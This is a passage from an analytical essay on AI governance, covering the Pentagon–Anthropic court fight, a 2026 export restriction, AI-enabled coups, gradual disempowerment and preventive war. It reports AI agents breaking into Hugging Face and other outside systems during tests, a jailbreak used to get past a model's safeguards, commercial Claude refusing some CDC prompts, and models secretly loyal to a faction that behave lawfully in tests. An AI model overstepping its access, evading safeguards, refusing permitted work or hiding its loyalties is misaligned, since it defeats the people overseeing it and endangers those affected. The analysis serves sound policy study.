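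On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Hegseth said on social media that Anthropic's status as a supply chain risk was now "confirmed", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). A Pentagon spokesman said the ruling completely validated the department's position.

Both rulings can stand because the laws use different words. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers manipulation by "any person".

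| | California district court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | FASCSA |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Hostile intent | Necessary, and absent here | Unnecessary |
| Why Hegseth acted | To punish criticism | Because contract talks failed |
| Lack of a hearing beforehand | Unconstitutional | Excusable in an emergency |
| Outcome | Permanent ban on enforcing the designation | Designation remains in force |

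The statutes' wording does not fully explain why the courts disagreed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that they also differed on whether the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. That is a question of fact, and the answer can't depend on which statute the Pentagon used.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Morse expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels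 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can order its contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, but according to Mondaq they do not have to until a contracting officer tells them in writing.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Hegseth answered that the president and the American people should decide, not "unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. Michael also complained that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call for permission whenever it needed an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or refuse to do business with it, but argues that a vital supplier creates uncertainty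 when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Amodei also said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He claimed only the right to say what Claude could safely do and to refuse to sell it for certain purposes. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He objected to mass surveillance partly because AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so requiring surveillance to be lawful offers less protection than it seems to. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

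Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The Pentagon has the better case that a supplier may not veto a particular operation, and Anthropic says it agrees. But Anthropic has the better case on whether the state may punish a company for refusing to sell on the state's terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in Washington, argued that the law does not treat open and honest enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk.

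The Pentagon has a stronger technical argument than the one it abandoned. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so its policy was only a contractual promise. But developers also train models to refuse some requests, and a refusal in battle could be dangerous even if nobody intended harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Washington judges accepted the Pentagon's fear that people might die if a model refused during an operation. Their evidence included a 2025 incident in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Every developer's models can refuse, and the Pentagon tests each model before using it, which should reveal many such refusals, so the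 argument supports careful testing better than it supports a ban on one company.

OpenAI's position makes the ban even harder to explain. In July it published principles stating that its Pentagon contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Those limits look much like the two that Anthropic refused to drop. OpenAI's contracts may let the Pentagon judge what counts as a breach, which would fit the company's statement that companies should help inform such decisions but not make them alone. The Pentagon may also have objected less to the limits than to a supplier defending them in public.

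The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic could affect companies that have nothing to do with AI. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the ruling may turn a power aimed at hostile suppliers against domestic ones. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a haulage firm would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send unprotected staff into a war zone.

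### The export restriction of June 2026

The Pentagon had tried to stop its own suppliers from using Claude. The Commerce Department went further and restricted what Anthropic could offer to anyone else. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received an order on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company disabled both models for every customer, presumably because it could not quickly establish each user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

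The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, wrote that Amazon had reportedly shown officials a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5. The White House worried that China could use it. Anthropic believed that the jailbreak affected Fable 5 and consisted mainly of asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration had found only minor, known vulnerabilities, which other companies' models could find without a jailbreak.

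Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small, but its broader argument does not depend on the problem being small. It argued that because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic still wanted Congress to pass a law letting the government block unsafe models through a fair and open process based on technical evidence.

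The Commerce Department began to ease the controls on 26 June by allowing a small group of American cybersecurity firms to use Mythos 5. Four days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the licence requirement in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on safety protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

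This is the clearest case of soft nationalisation so far. The government gained a say over future models without passing a new law or buying a share in the company. The temporary controls probably gave it more influence than a permanent ban would have, because Anthropic could get its customers back by agreeing to terms. The controls also hurt other countries. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

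### Agents that broke into outside systems

The June order concerned what people might do with a model, but in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test although no person had told them to attack it. AI agents entered other outside systems in 2026, including an Australian government portal, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

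Legislators and regulators reacted mainly by investigating. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach. At the end of that month, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC's inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the breach cannot have prompted it. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over its testing practices. The company called the suit unfair.

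OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules in September. Broadband Breakfast reports that the company told California's governor in October that it supported a legal requirement for effective shutdown controls and yearly independent audits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has called technical kill switches redundant.

The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's label for Anthropic, Trump signed an accord on superintelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press called the accord an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. Trump called these promises morally binding, but nobody can enforce them in court. In October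 he appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the government's work on superintelligence.

An auditor could still make a difference, since an outsider who finds a dangerous fault is harder to ignore than an employee who does. But a company might not delay a profitable model on an auditor's advice, and the accord leaves that choice to the company unless the government uses one of its other instruments.

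### Europe and China

The European Union has adopted the kind of statutory process that Anthropic said it wanted. Its AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models, order them to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge the fine in court. Most leading developers are based outside the EU, so the Commission can keep a model out of Europe but cannot stop a company from building it.

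China relies more on prior approval. Companies must generally pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public, and the authorities also check whether its answers are politically acceptable. State bodies hold "golden shares" of about 1 per cent in units of several large internet companies, which can bring a seat on the board. Companies also have Communist Party committees. Through these channels, the government can closely influence a private developer while owning almost none of it, which supports the soft nationalisation thesis in a very different political system.

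### Should governments own the developers?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state takeover in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared a private company controlling superintelligence to one with its own nuclear arsenal, and predicted that the government would step in before the end of the decade. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Neither proposal necessarily requires the state to buy the companies. Aschenbrenner expected something closer to a joint venture or a defence contract, which would also count as soft nationalisation.

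His argument is partly about legitimacy. He thinks a government with elections, courts and a military chain of command should make decisions that could determine the balance of world power, not a few executives. But an elected president still needs legal authority to take private property. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. A lawful nationalisation would therefore probably need an act of Congress and an enormous sum of money.

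Security is a stronger argument. Aschenbrenner thought that AI companies could not protect their models from foreign intelligence services, and that only a government could provide the necessary secrecy and physical protection. The Manhattan Project is a poor example of such secrecy, because Soviet spies worked inside it. In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, asked whether the West should have only one AGI project. They thought the effect on security was unclear, because a single project would be easier to guard than several but rivals would try harder to break into it.

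States have run large technical projects before, and a government could hire the people who now build AI if it could persuade them to stay. But the Manhattan Project did not have to absorb an established private industry, whereas the AI industry now employs tens of thousands of people and its technology is used in much of the economy. The Anthropic case gives some reason to doubt that officials understand the technology well enough to manage it, because the Pentagon's formal justification assumed that Anthropic could alter installed models, which it cannot do. A state-owned developer's engineers could correct such mistakes if officials listened to them.

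Hadshar and Davidson objected mainly that a single state project would concentrate power. Competing developers can expose each other's failures, and their customers can switch. A single project would remove that check and give the people controlling it a lead over everyone else. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that centralising development would be a mistake. Private development would also concentrate power if one company got far ahead, and Aschenbrenner would say that a constitution restrains a president better than a corporate board restrains its chief executive.

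The Pentagon dispute illustrates the objection. Anthropic could refuse two uses of Claude because it owned the model, and it could sue when the government punished it. If the state had owned the company, officials could have removed both restrictions with an internal order. Anyone who wanted to stop them would have had to find out about those uses and then rely on a law that already prohibited them.

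## Could advanced AI let a few people, or the systems themselves, take power from citizens?

In August 1991, opponents of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms detained him and sent tanks into Moscow. They wanted KGB special forces to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, but officers in those units balked and the assault never happened. The coup collapsed on its third day. Its leaders held the top military and police posts in the Soviet Union, but they still needed people willing to attack the building.

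### Why rulers need other people

Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay an order or leak it, and taxpayers can hide their income or stop work. Rulers know this and mostly avoid orders that too many people would refuse, so the possibility of refusal limits their power even when nobody refuses. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states gave their subjects more say partly because they needed their taxes and military service.

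AI could weaken this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Suppose a plot needs 20 army units, and each commander has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is only about 12 per cent. If copies of one AI model ran the units, they would probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance that all 20 obey would be close to the chance that one does. Real officers' choices are less independent than in this example, because officers watch one another and often join the side they expect to win. Even so, a plotter has to win over many people, whereas with AI he might only need control of the model's training. But if the model reliably refused, he would get none of the 20 units.

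### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) ask how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power illegitimately. The group might be a president and his aides, senior officers, or the executives of an AI developer.

One danger is that a head of government openly demands AI systems that obey him personally. He could justify this as ordinary discipline, since soldiers and civil servants also follow orders. But they swear loyalty to a constitution or a country, and some would refuse a plainly illegal command that a system trained only to obey would carry out.

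Loyalty could also be secret. Someone with enough access to a developer's training process could make a model that behaves lawfully in tests but is secretly loyal to a particular person or group. Because AI systems help build their successors, this loyalty might spread to later models, including any the developer sells to the army. The army might not discover it until a model acted on it.

A group could also gain power by keeping the best systems to itself. It would then have the equivalent of a vast staff of strategists, hackers and weapons researchers, while the officials meant to restrain it had weaker tools. A single state-run AI project would increase this risk.

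Many of the safeguards resemble those used in banking and the armed forces, where no one person can authorise the most dangerous actions. Davidson and colleagues want developers to write into their model specifications that AI systems must not help anyone seize power illegitimately. Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties, and strong security could stop insiders from altering a model. Legislatures and courts could have access to systems as capable as the executive's. An army could buy AI systems from several developers so that one corrupted model would not control all its units.

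The safeguards conflict with what some buyers want. In the Anthropic case, the Pentagon argued that a model's refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. That is a reasonable fear, but a system that never refuses would be as useful to someone trying to seize power as to a lawful commander. Training AI to obey the law is one possible compromise, though someone must still decide what the law requires.

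Critics can reply that courts and armies have stopped such attempts before. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law, while many of the soldiers avoided using force. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. Coups are also rare in rich, long-established democracies. Armies replace equipment slowly, and anyone who wanted an AI army loyal to himself would first need engineers to build it, generals to accept it and legislators to fund it.

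This is a good reason to think that a coup of this kind is not close in such countries, but a weaker reason for confidence about a world with automated armies. AI would remove the reluctance that the South Korean soldiers showed, and the court had no troops of its own to enforce its judgment. Governments could also automate their forces for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of recruits or fear of a rival, without anyone intending a coup at the time.

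An automated army would also be dangerous if its systems pursued goals that nobody gave them. Few people would then be able to disarm the systems or refuse their orders. Checking a model for hidden loyalty to a person is technically similar to checking it for hidden goals of its own, so progress on one should help with the other.

### Gradual disempowerment

Citizens could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen as firms, officials and consumers make many ordinary decisions to use AI where they once relied on people. Each decision might be sensible, and every AI system might do what its owner asked.

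One argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve human wishes fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so serving people too badly would damage the systems themselves. A café, for example, serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent.

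If AI did the work instead, both supports would weaken. A strike would achieve little, and households would have less to spend unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a state that relied on human soldiers and planners might fall behind one that used AI. Employing people also brings taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. Workers would have less reason to learn skills they expected AI to replace, which would make replacing them easier.

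A government that taxed AI profits would depend less on having educated and productive citizens. AI surveillance could let the police break up protests before they grew. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might need another AI system to understand what they were allowed to do.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today and still vote, but AI systems make or shape most important decisions, and politicians approve what the systems recommend. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The first could lead to the second, because comfortable people with no bargaining power would have no way to resist if conditions worsened.

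Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who once funded the government would live on its payments, so the government would gain leverage over them. They suggest measuring the loss of influence early, for example by tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes, but admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

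The argument depends on AI continuing to advance while people lose their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in several accounts of gradual disempowerment. The assumption may be wrong, because people who lose their jobs can still vote, sue and riot in the countries that contain the data centres and power stations AI needs. English farm labourers slowed the spread of threshing machines for decades by breaking them. But resistance would have to come early, while governments still needed the people resisting, and it would have to happen in several countries, or development might move elsewhere.

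Kulveit and colleagues also rely on the comparison between AI-funded and oil-funded states, but Norway is a harder case for the theory. It has remained a secure democracy since becoming a major oil producer in the 1970s, even though its oil fund now pays for roughly a quarter of government spending. It is also unclear whether oil makes most countries less free. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing resource income did not generally weaken democracy. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm appeared after the 1970s, once governments had taken control of oil income that foreign companies used to keep.

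Norway had held competitive elections for generations before the oil money arrived, so strong institutions may protect other democracies in the same way. But Norwegians still do most of their country's work, pay most of its taxes and serve in its army. We can therefore infer from Norway only that a democracy can survive when its government depends less on taxpayers, not what happens when the government also stops needing workers, officials and soldiers.

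Politicians court pensioners for their votes, even though pensioners do little paid work and no army depends on them. Those votes count partly because the officials who run elections and the police who enforce the results are people who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If AI replaced these officials and police as well as workers and soldiers, pensioners and everyone else would be less secure.

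### The narrow corridor

Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about institutions that no longer need people. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, add the opposite danger, that the state could become too weak to govern. They borrow Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor" between the despotic Leviathan, a state that its citizens cannot restrain, and the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order, provide services or protect anyone's rights. Freedom survives inside the corridor, where state and society are strong enough to check each other.

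The corridor is narrow because officials and private groups both keep trying to gain power, and because the right balance differs between countries, so one country cannot simply copy another's institutions. Technology can also upset the balance. Factories brought workers together, which made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Democracies adapted with social insurance and collective bargaining. Observers have credited the internet with a similar effect in the Arab Spring, when protesters organised against several governments.

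Advanced AI could strengthen both sides at once, as these examples from Bullock and colleagues illustrate.

| Activity | How AI could strengthen the state | How AI could strengthen citizens and private groups |
|---|---|---|
| Watching and hiding | Software could analyse every camera feed continuously. | People could use synthetic identities and better encryption. |
| Handling money | Officials could follow electronic payments in detail. | People could build financial structures too intricate for officials to follow. |
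| Organising | Agencies could consult millions of citizens on a policy. | Large groups could bargain and act together through AI agents. |
| Administering rules | AI agents could process many cases in parallel. | Billions of private AI agents could create more activity than officials can track. |

Bullock and colleagues also think that a state could become oppressive by enforcing its existing laws perfectly. In 2022 the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs. The software had learned this from human drivers, who often do it when a junction is empty. Rolling stops are illegal, but police usually ignore them. If cameras recorded every such offence and software issued every fine, a law that people had tolerated because police enforced it leniently could become intolerable. Bullock and colleagues think one benefit is that legislators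 might finally repeal bad laws.

Human discretion can be unfair too. The US tax authority audited many recipients of a tax credit for low-paid workers because simple software could check their returns, and Black single mothers suffered disproportionately. A more capable system could consider unusual circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich. Replacing officials therefore doesn't always harm citizens. The effect depends partly on whether citizens can challenge the system's decisions.

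Bullock and colleagues recommend staying in the corridor through strong technical safeguards, institutions that keep human oversight meaningful, and rules that can adapt as AI improves. They also favour privacy technologies that let an agency check one fact about a person without seeing the rest of the file. They expect human officials in many offices to supervise groups of AI agents. But an official who must approve thousands of recommendations a day could end up approving nearly all of them, so that the human would be in charge only formally.

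AI strengthens citizens, which is a strong objection to any prediction of inevitable tyranny. The corridor argument already allows for this, so it is more balanced but harder to test, because either a stronger or a weaker state would fit it. The outcome probably depends on who gets the best systems. A government can usually afford more computing power than a protest movement, and it can restrict what companies sell, as Washington did in June 2026. But a criminal group needs only one capable, unrestricted system, so a state could dominate peaceful protesters and still fail to control hackers.

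### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps rulers control protest comes from facial recognition software, an earlier and simpler technology. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied how local authorities in China bought it and what happened afterwards. According to ScienceBlog, they used records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

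Beraja and colleagues first asked whether unrest led the police to buy AI. Local public security agencies bought slightly more of it just before an episode of unrest and much more in the quarter after. Local economic changes might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers also looked at unrest they could attribute to weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors, and found a similar result. Agencies in areas with unrest also bought more high-resolution cameras. Agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police and moved towards skilled desk jobs, which is direct evidence that AI can reduce a state's need for people.

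Testing whether the software worked was harder because police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it seem to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how areas reacted to weather that usually brings more unrest. Such weather produced less unrest in prefectures that had already built up more public security AI. AI that other government departments had bought made no such difference, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or more modern local governments.

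The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of its first politically motivated contract, a firm had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent, some of them for commercial customers. It was also three times as likely to begin exporting. Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which unrest leads the state to buy AI, the purchases help firms to improve it, and better AI strengthens the regime. Unlike the railways that the tsars feared in the nineteenth century, this innovation makes rulers more secure.

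Beraja and colleagues could not observe officials' motives, so they counted a contract as politically motivated if a public security agency signed it in an area with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their unrest data come from news reports, so if heavier surveillance also discouraged reporting, the software would seem more effective than it was.

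China was already an autocracy, so the results cannot show whether the same cameras would turn a democracy into one. Police officers also still have to make the arrests when facial recognition is used. The study therefore supports the claim that AI can make a loyal police force more effective, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a ruler could do without one.

### The handover dispute

In November 2026 a dispute broke out over whether humans should voluntarily give up some power, rather than lose it against their will as in the coup and surveillance cases. Axios reported on 25 November that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarised the report as describing a consensus among some employees associated with Dario Amodei, the company's chief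 executive. Axios's claim rests on unnamed sources, and Anthropic disputed it.

Amodei wrote, "I think turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea," in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes. He compared rule by AI with autocracy. Advocates of both can promise faster and better decisions, but he would reject the offer even if the promise were true, because people would lose legitimate government and the right to govern themselves.

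The opposing case can be based on Joseph Raz's test of authority, which is whether people act better by obeying it. A wise enough AI system might pass. But Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, and choosing a government is plausibly one of them. A voluntary handover of power would also be hard to reverse if the system turned out to be less wise than people thought.

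Shortly before the Axios report, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had also rejected the idea. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote, in a post that Common Dreams reported. He urged the industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of this but complained that Wang had not offered an alternative. Fithian proposed that developers stop training new frontier models and that a deal be negotiated with China.

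The leaders agree in public, so the disagreement is over whether they can avoid a handover while building ever more capable systems. Amodei distinguishes AI that governs people from AI that drives a car or designs a drug. He accepts much of the second kind, but he says, for example, that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he accused rivals of "vibes-based" positioning for praising human agency while releasing products that automate more and more work.

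If Kulveit and colleagues are right, his distinction offers less protection than it seems to. In their account, citizens lose influence because AI takes over ordinary tasks, including those of soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, even if nobody appoints it to govern. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" described a similar pressure inside organisations. He wrote that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but "no matter what the original goal, organizations converge to bringing it about faster". Mowshowitz concludes that every alternative to a handoff he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

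Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process should first decide whether to build AGI at all, a question companies have answered without asking voters. Amodei told CBS in September that he could accept some form of joint governance by several elected governments. He feared a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company. He also said such an arrangement would take years to set up, and Anthropic has not offered to stop development while governments work on it.

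## Could a race for advanced AI lead one state to attack another?

A government that fears losing power because of another country's AI cannot vote, strike or go to court there, as citizens can, but it can attack. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of when states attack a rival that is growing stronger, and most of it predates AI.

### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

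In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight, since war destroys lives and property and leaves the two sides with less to share. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 10, each has an even chance of winning it, and each would suffer losses worth 1 from fighting. War is then worth 4 to each state on average. Any peaceful division that gave one state between 4 and 6 would leave both at least as well off as a war. Even a greedy state would want to avoid the losses from fighting, so greed doesn't explain why the two would refuse such a division.

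Fearon gave two main explanations for war. States know more about their own strength and determination than their rivals do, and they have reasons to bluff, so each may hold out for more than the other will give. They may also face a commitment problem, if one side could gain by breaking a deal later. He also considered prizes that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but doubted that these explain many wars, because states can usually compensate each other in other ways.

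AI could make misjudgement more likely, partly because its strength is hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. The fear that a rival will soon become much stronger is a commitment problem rather than a misjudgement, and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains how it can lead to war.

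A rising state would like to avoid war by promising to treat its declining rival generously later. But by then it will be strong enough to break the promise, so the declining state can rely only on what it receives before the shift. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can make up for each year's loss with concessions in the same year. If the shift is large and sudden, no concession the rising state can make now is enough, and the declining state does better by fighting while it still has a good chance of winning. This can happen even if neither government is mistaken about anything.

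### A worked example

Two hypothetical states dispute a prize worth 1 unit a year, such as control of a trade route. Each values next year's prize at 0.9 of this year's, so the prize is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 units in all. One state is about to fall behind because its rival is close to building advanced AI.

1. If the declining state attacks now, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole prize for good, and the war costs it 1. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.
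2. If it waits a year, its chance of winning falls to 10 per cent. Fighting would then be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so its rival could offer it nothing and still expect it not to fight.
3. The most the rival can give it in the meantime is the whole of this year's prize. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.
4. Since 4 is more than 1, it attacks.

The rival would gladly promise it a share of later years' prizes to make up the difference, but nobody could make the rival pay.

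A much smaller shift would also lead to war. If the declining state's chance of winning next year is q, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (10q − 1), or 0.1 + 9q. That is less than the 4 it expects from fighting now whenever q is below about 43 per cent, so a one-year loss of more than about 7 percentage points leads to war. A slower decline need not lead to war. If the same state lost 5 points a year for eight years, it would also end up at 10 per cent, but its rival could give it enough each year to keep the peace. In the first year, the rival would have to give up 85 per cent of that year's prize.

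The declining state could have a reason to attack even if it thinks AI will probably disappoint and the large shift won't happen. Suppose it thinks the fall to 10 per cent has a probability b, and that otherwise its position next year will still be worth 4. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 × (1 − b), which is less than 4 once b exceeds one-sixth, or about 17 per cent.

A higher cost of war would weaken the declining state's motive to attack. If war cost it 4 instead of 1, fighting now would be worth 5 − 4 = 1, no more than peace, and the motive would disappear. The cost could easily be that high between nuclear powers. If a nuclear war would cost 100, ten times the value of the prize, a 3 per cent chance of one would raise the expected cost of an attack from 1 to 4.

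| What the declining state expects | Value of attacking now | Most that peace can give | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its chance falls from 50% to 10% | 4 | 1 | Attacks |
| Its chance falls from 50% to 45% | 4 | 4.15 | Keeps the peace |
| A 25% risk of the fall to 10% | 4 | 3.7 | Attacks |
| A 10% risk of the fall to 10% | 4 | 4.24 | Keeps the peace |
| Its chance falls to 10%, but war costs 4 | 1 | 1 | Has no reason to attack |

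These results depend on the assumptions that both states know the odds and the costs, can divide the prize, and care only about average outcomes. They also depend on the assumption that the stronger state takes everything its strength allows. If its rival expected gentler treatment, peace would be worth more to the rival, so a leading state might try to show restraint in advance.

The example also assumes that a war settles the dispute permanently, which is doubtful for AI. Bombing a data centre destroys chips and buildings, but the engineers' knowledge survives, and copies of the models may too. An attack that caused only a year or two of delay would be worth much less than 4.

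### When a preventive attack is most likely

The most detailed attempt to apply this reasoning to AI is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation. It examines how AGI would affect international stability if technical progress continued. Its framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes in the newsletter *Import AI 430*.

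One variable is how far and how fast leaders expect power to shift. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be quick and the first country's lead to last. If armies and businesses take years to adopt AI, countries that are behind have time to catch up. Likewise, in the worked example, a fall of 40 points in one year leads to war, but the same fall over eight years does not.

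The risk of an attack also depends on how well it would work. A country whose AI programme depended on a few enormous data centres would be a tempting target, because destroying them could set the programme back a long way. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend data centres that are dispersed, hardened against attack and able to take over from one another. These measures would make AI more expensive to develop, so a country in a hurry might not adopt them.

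The attacker must also weigh the drawbacks of each method. A cyberattack is cheap and hard to trace, but its victim might recover within weeks. Missiles would do more lasting damage but would be far more likely to start a war.

The remaining variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. This includes the fear that a stronger rival would make intolerable demands without using force. France would presumably worry less than China about an American lead in AI, even if the lead were the same size.

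Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios and concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms. According to the abstract of the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one.

The worked example suggests one possible reason, though not necessarily theirs. If a state has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, fighting is worth 8, and the state will attack if it expects that chance to fall by little more than 2 percentage points in a year. A state with a 50 per cent chance would tolerate a fall of nearly 7 points. The dominant state already expects most of the prize every year, so its rival has little left to offer as compensation.

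The history of nuclear weapons somewhat supports the low estimate. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, but Iraq and Syria, unlike the United States and China today, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

Other writers think an attack is much more likely. Patell and Guest note that estimates vary widely, and put Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) at the high end. Those three propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would threaten sabotage to keep the peace.

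### Does racing invite attack?

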